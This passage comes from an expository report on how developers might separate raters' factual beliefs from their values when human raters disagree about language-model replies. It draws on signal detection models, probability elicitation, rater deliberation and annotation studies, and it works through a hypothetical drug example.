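No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied these methods to people who rate model replies. Reliability models such as RE-PO come closest, but they give each rater one reliability figure and don't separate sensitivity from threshold.

The most suitable data contain replies that a developer can check without asking anyone's opinion, such as a program with tests, a date or a sum. As with test questions, the developer doesn't have to infer the right answer from agreement among raters, so even a mistake that every rater made would show up.

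Suppose one reply is correct, the other is wrong, and the two are otherwise alike. A rater who picks the reply that seems more likely to be correct will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 92% for the first two raters in the table and 76% for the third. This probability doesn't depend on the rater's threshold, so these pairs measure skill but not caution.

To estimate a rater's threshold, a developer needs pairs in which one reply gives a definite answer and the other doesn't. For example, one reply might name a diagnosis and the other might suggest seeing a doctor. If the developer knows whether each diagnosis was right, choosing a correct one counts as a hit and choosing a wrong one counts as a false alarm. The resulting threshold measures how sure the rater wants to be before preferring a definite answer. As before, it reflects a mixture of the rater's beliefs and values.

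All of this assumes that raters are trying to choose the correct reply. Suppose a rater compares two programs and picks the tidier one 70% of the time, whether or not it passes its tests. The rater's estimated sensitivity is zero, but we can't tell from the test results whether the rater lacks skill or has different priorities. The rater may be unable to spot the bug, or may have spotted it and decided that a tidy program with a small bug is easier to work with than a messy one that runs.

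Many disagreements also have little to do with anything a developer could check. In both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, verbosity played a part in more diverging pairs than errors did. Medical advice can be checked only in part, because researchers can establish how often a drug causes strokes but no trial will show whether the risk is worth taking.

Harm, this section's first example, is less clear-cut than it looked in the table. Some cases are matters of fact, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for a weapon. But whether a crude joke is harmful depends on what one counts as harm, so the "true" label would have to come from a policy or a panel. A rater who defined harm differently would then get a low sensitivity, as if they had failed to see something.

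## What can be learned by informing or questioning the raters?

A developer who learns that a drug is harmful doesn't know what a rater thought of it, but can ask the rater. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should ask people for probabilities, because choices alone don't separate what people expect from what they want.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Many people offer half. A selfish player may do this because a smaller offer might be refused, though experimenters had taken it as a sign that people care about fairness. Suppose a selfish player with $10 thinks that the other player has a two-thirds chance of accepting $4 and is certain to accept $5. Offering $4 earns 2/3 × $6 = $4 on average, while offering $5 earns $5, so the selfish player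 offers half. Manski considers a selfish player and one who cares equally about both players, each with three possible sets of expectations. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

Economists usually avoided the problem by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible, because a student predicting what a degree will earn faces the same difficulties as the economists who study that question and disagree. The developer in the previous section made the same mistake by assuming that a rater knew the true share of harmful replies.

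In the drug example, the first and fourth raters make the same choices among all the replies. For both, the harm weighted by its probability counts three times as much as the benefit weighted by its probability. If a developer asked them how likely the drug was to be safe, the first would answer 50%, which gives L = 3, and the fourth 25%, which gives L = 1.

### How far to trust a stated probability

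Manski reports that people answer questions about the percent chance of an event as willingly as other survey questions, and that they use the whole scale. Many researchers had expected people to refuse such questions or to answer only 0, 50 or 100. Respondents mostly round to the nearest 5%, except near 0 and 100, where they use single percentage points.

Suppose a rater's choices show the same probability-weighted ratio of three as the first and fourth raters' choices. Rounding then matters little in the middle of the scale, where reports of 50% and 55% give L = 3 and L = 3.7, but it matters a lot near the ends, where 95% gives L = 57 and 97% gives L = 97. Manski thinks people answer 50% only somewhat too often, but Gouret (2015) describes the frequency of that answer as an embarrassment to researchers and suspects that some people use it to mean "I don't know".

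It is also hard to check whether people report what they really think. Researchers can pay them by a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. A common version deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.25 by reporting 0.5 or 0.9. Manski notes that this works only if the researcher can find out what happened and the person doesn't mind risk. It also assumes that money is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. A husband who would enjoy money less after his wife's death, for example, would do best to overstate her chance of surviving. This is less of a problem for raters, because a stranger's reaction to a drug hardly changes what a dollar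 is worth to them.

Surveys have compared the chances people give to events with how often those events happen. In 1994, working men in the US put their average chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15%, and 15% of a new sample had none in 1995. They put their average chance of a burglary at 16%, but 5% of the new sample reported one. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds gave themselves an average 20.3% chance of dying before age 20, when the historical rate was 0.4%.

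A wrong answer can still help separate beliefs from values, as long as the person believes it. A man who buys an alarm because he really expects a burglary isn't unusually cautious. But the same survey can't show whether the teenagers believed their figure or just picked a number to express a vague sense of danger.

Better evidence would come from checking whether people act on the numbers they give. Manski cites a 1966 study in which people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. Stated probabilities also give detail that words leave out. When he asked 50 people about voting in the 2000 US election, ten said they would "probably" vote, but six of those ten put the chance at 100% and one put it at 40%. A rater who is "fairly sure" that a reply is accurate may be just as hard to interpret.

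In a 2003 study that Manski describes, Delavande asked young women in Chicago how effective they thought various contraceptives were and what side effects they expected, then combined their answers with their choices to estimate what they valued. A developer would need something close to this for medical advice. Manski warns that such a model still needs assumptions about how preferences vary across people, and that these assumptions can't be tested with the data.

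### Telling raters the facts

A developer could also change what raters believe. For example, the four raters who each choose the recommendation 26.9% of the time could read a reliable report about the drug before choosing again.

| Rater | No report | Report that the drug is safe | Report that the drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.9% | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| Second | 26.9% | 73.1% | 15.9% |
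| Third | 26.9% | 62.2% | 7.6% |
| Fourth | 26.9% | 88.1% | 11.9% |

Now each rater has a different record. If the drug is certainly safe, the recommendation is worth 1 and the log-odds of choosing it equal β. If it is certainly harmful, the log-odds equal −β × L. Without a report, the log-odds are an average of these two, weighted by the rater's belief, so

p = (log-odds with no report − log-odds if harmful) / (log-odds if safe − log-odds if harmful)

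The second rater's log-odds are 1 after the safe report, −1.67 after the harmful one and −1 with no report. The first figure gives β = 1, the second gives L = 1.67, and the formula gives p = 0.67 / 2.67 = 0.25.

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves a general version of this result. An analyst can identify both beliefs and values from choices that vary at random, even if values depend on the state of the world, by observing those choices under two amounts of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One amount is enough if the analyst knows how the information relates to the truth.

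The drug calculation assumes that raters believe the report completely and that it doesn't change their values or how consistently they choose. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), summarizing an earlier talk, explains that Lu's theory also requires information to affect beliefs but not tastes. The drug calculation also assumes that the benefit counts as 1 for everyone. Doubling a rater's benefit and harm while halving β leaves p and the ratio L unchanged, so this assumption is needed only to compare raters' consistency or how strongly they feel.

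A developer can check some of this. If the model is right, the log-odds with no report must lie between the other two. The developer could also tell the raters that the drug is safe for 80% of users. The model predicts that the first rater would then choose the recommendation 55.0% of the time and the second 61.5%. Different results would show that at least one assumption is false.

Telling raters that the drug is safe can hide a difference in values that telling them it is harmful would reveal. Take two raters who share the belief p = 0.5 and have β = 1, but one has L = 3 and the other L = 1. They choose the recommendation 26.9% and 50% of the time, respectively. After reading that the drug is safe, both choose it 73.1% of the time, because how bad the harm would be no longer matters. A developer who gave only reassuring reports would therefore wrongly conclude that the raters had disagreed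 because their beliefs differed. After reading that the drug is harmful, they choose it 4.7% and 26.9% of the time, which shows that their values differ.

Nobody can honestly give one person both reports about the same drug. The developer would have to ask raters to suppose each report in turn, use many similar drugs, or give different reports to different people. The last option yields results only for groups. Asking raters to suppose also has a drawback, because a rater who imagines a safe drug may also imagine that it is well tested and effective. The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 choices under each report, the first rater's estimated L could easily be off by 1.5.

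### Separating the facts from the rule

If raters can answer factual questions, a developer might collect the facts from them and apply the values afterwards. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking them directly for a judgement. The researchers wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

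One group of online workers said which features each object had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. Another group read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each of the four settings had 2,000 objects, and 20 people from each group judged every object.

The answers of workers who were asked only the factual questions implied more violations than other workers found when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A third group answered the factual questions after reading the purpose of the task, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", but their answers still differed significantly from the direct judgements. Models trained on the factual answers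 also predicted the direct judgements worse than models trained on those judgements did, by about as much as if 20% to 40% of the labels had been randomly corrupted.

Part of the gap may come from combining three answers. If a worker wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time, an object with none of the three has a 14% chance of counting as a violation. But workers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they hadn't seen the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people treat a wrong accusation as worse than a wrong description, so they give the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

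The previous section's threshold model shows how this could work. Suppose half the objects break the rule and a worker has a sensitivity of 2. If the worker considers a false accusation and a miss equally bad when describing an object, they report a violation half the time. If they consider a false accusation three times as bad as a miss when applying the rule, they report a violation only 37% of the time, though neither the evidence nor their beliefs have changed.

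A yes-or-no answer about a fact can include a value judgement about which mistake is worse. Asking raters for a probability would avoid that in principle. It wouldn't help with a question such as whether a dog is large, since two people who know the dog's exact weight can still answer differently.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues cite research in which people's reading of mixed evidence shifted to support the verdict they were reaching, and another study in which jurors convicted less often if they first estimated the chance that the defendant had done it. In their own experiment, judging the violation before or after the features made no significant difference. A developer who wants raters' beliefs as well as their choices would still do well to randomize the order, since a rater who has just rejected a drug may look for a reason to call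 it dangerous.

### Which disagreements discussion settles

Raters can also inform each other. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed each case in two rounds of text chat. Each worker then privately chose a final answer, which could be "irresolvable". After dropouts, 308 groups remained, a third of them with only two people.

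Workers also said why they thought the group had disagreed. Discussions were less likely to end in agreement when more members blamed personal taste, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. According to the fitted model, a group with an even chance of agreeing when nobody blamed taste would have about a 10% chance if everyone did, other things being equal. This fits the idea that argument corrects beliefs more easily than it changes tastes. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and they may have called a case subjective because they had failed to persuade each other. Also, the sarcasm cases as a whole were no less likely to be resolved than the more factual ones.

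Workers seem to have learned from discussion rather than just given in, because they were more accurate afterward on sentences with known answers. Workers who reconsidered alone, or after seeing only how others had voted, showed no detectable improvement. This suggests that the arguments mattered, although those two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. *Cicero* (2019) also found that live discussion helps on this kind of task, raising workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed people general justifications.

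Groups also agreed more often when one member wrote much more than another. This could reflect deference, or one member may have noticed something and explained it. The second explanation fits the finding that, among resolved cases with known answers, such groups were more often right. Schaekermann and colleagues argue that their design discouraged groupthink, because groups split two to one adopted the majority's answer only about half the time. Their test can't show how many of the dissenters who changed sides were convinced. The researchers also offered 50 cents for each case on which everyone in the group gave the correct answer, so a dissenter who was unsure had a reason to concede.

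### Explaining an answer and judging it later

Raters who explain a choice may mention the belief behind it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it.

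The annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it, and 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one such error. The table shows the effect of keeping only the labels with an accepted explanation. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

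| Labels kept | Different labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own author | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three annotators | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The middle row is the most informative. Agreement rose when annotators withdrew only their own answers, which suggests that part of the original disagreement was error, but much of the disagreement remained. The rise in the last row is partly automatic because the researchers removed the labels that most other annotators rejected.

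One case shows why people withdrew answers. The first of two sentences put the price of a newspaper insert "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents isn't $5. Another explained that the first sentence gives only the lowest price. When the first annotator later saw both explanations, they rejected their own, although two of the other annotators still accepted it. The first annotator probably noticed their own mistake, but might have deferred to a reason that sounded better.

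*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate the difficulty of each sentence pair separately from lasting differences between annotators. For preference data, the written reasons may be more useful than the second judgement. A rater who writes "this drug causes strokes" has stated a belief that the developer can check, while one who writes "any risk is too much" has stated a value. Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed that reasons can mislead, but those raters were explaining a choice that the page had presented as theirs, whereas these annotators gave their reasons as they labelled.

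### Evidence and instructions for people who rate model replies

These experiments used images, reviews and short sentences. No one appears to have given evidence about the facts to randomly chosen raters of language model replies and measured how much disagreement remained. The driving study from an earlier section came close, but its crash video may have changed people's values along with their beliefs about the car.

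There is reason to expect that informing raters would change their choices, because they often miss factual errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of long replies that differed in factual accuracy but hardly at all in style. Three raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate reply in 76.8% of the rest. If two such raters wanted only the truth and made their mistakes independently, they would still disagree on 36% of pairs, which is more than InstructGPT's raters did on ordinary pairs.

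Some projects already try to prevent disagreement that comes from raters having different information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset whose raters had relevant degrees or work experience for technical subjects and could check facts, though not with language models. This probably removes some of that disagreement, but all the raters worked under the same conditions, so we can't tell from their choices how much. A developer could find out by not letting a randomly chosen group of raters check facts.

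Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot study to see whether clearer task instructions remove the disagreement or whether people are relying on personal judgement. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses more context to address ambiguous cases and deliberation to address real disagreement.

Instructions can also produce agreement by overriding what raters think. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA team that defined violence on television so strictly that its coders agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If a developer told raters always to reject a drug with any known risk, disagreement would fall sharply, but their beliefs and values would not change.

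### When disagreement ends or lasts for the wrong reason

Whether a disagreement ends once people have the facts is not a reliable test of whether it is informational or evaluative. People may give way because they are tired, want to be agreeable or trust whoever sounds most confident. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers to everyday questions were, with or without arguments for and against them written by GPT-4o. Depending on the questions and the arguments, the average rating changed in 42% to 71% of cases. A persuasive message can therefore make raters agree without making them right. This doesn't undermine the test if they really adopt the belief, but it does if they only choose what the message seems to call for.

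One way to check whether a rater learned something or only conceded to end a discussion is to give them a new prompt about the same drug a week later. A rater who learned that the drug is safe has reason to choose differently than they would have before, while one who only conceded has little.

Raters may also keep disagreeing because they don't believe the report, or because they draw different conclusions from it. One rater may think a trial settles the question while another suspects its patients were unusually healthy. Stevenson's union and company could keep disputing wages after reading the same figures, because each trusts a different way of measuring the cost of living.

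Partly trusting a report can look like a difference in values. Suppose the first rater partly trusts the reports, and moves from p = 0.5 to 0.9 after reading that the drug is safe and to 0.1 after reading that it is harmful. This rater chooses the recommendation 64.6% of the time after the first report and 6.9% of the time after the second. A developer who assumed complete trust would calculate L = 4.3 for this rater instead of 3. The developer would calculate L = 3 for someone with the same values who trusted the reports completely, and so would mistake a difference in trust for a difference in how much the two people fear harm.

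The remedy is to combine the two approaches and ask for a probability again after each report. If the rater answers 90% and 10%, the developer has two equations for the weights of the benefit and the harm:

0.9 × benefit − 0.1 × harm = 0.6

0.1 × benefit − 0.9 × harm = −2.6

The solution is a benefit of 1 and a harm of 3, which are the rater's real values. If two raters still report different probabilities after reading the same evidence, the developer also knows that any remaining disagreement may be at least partly about the facts.
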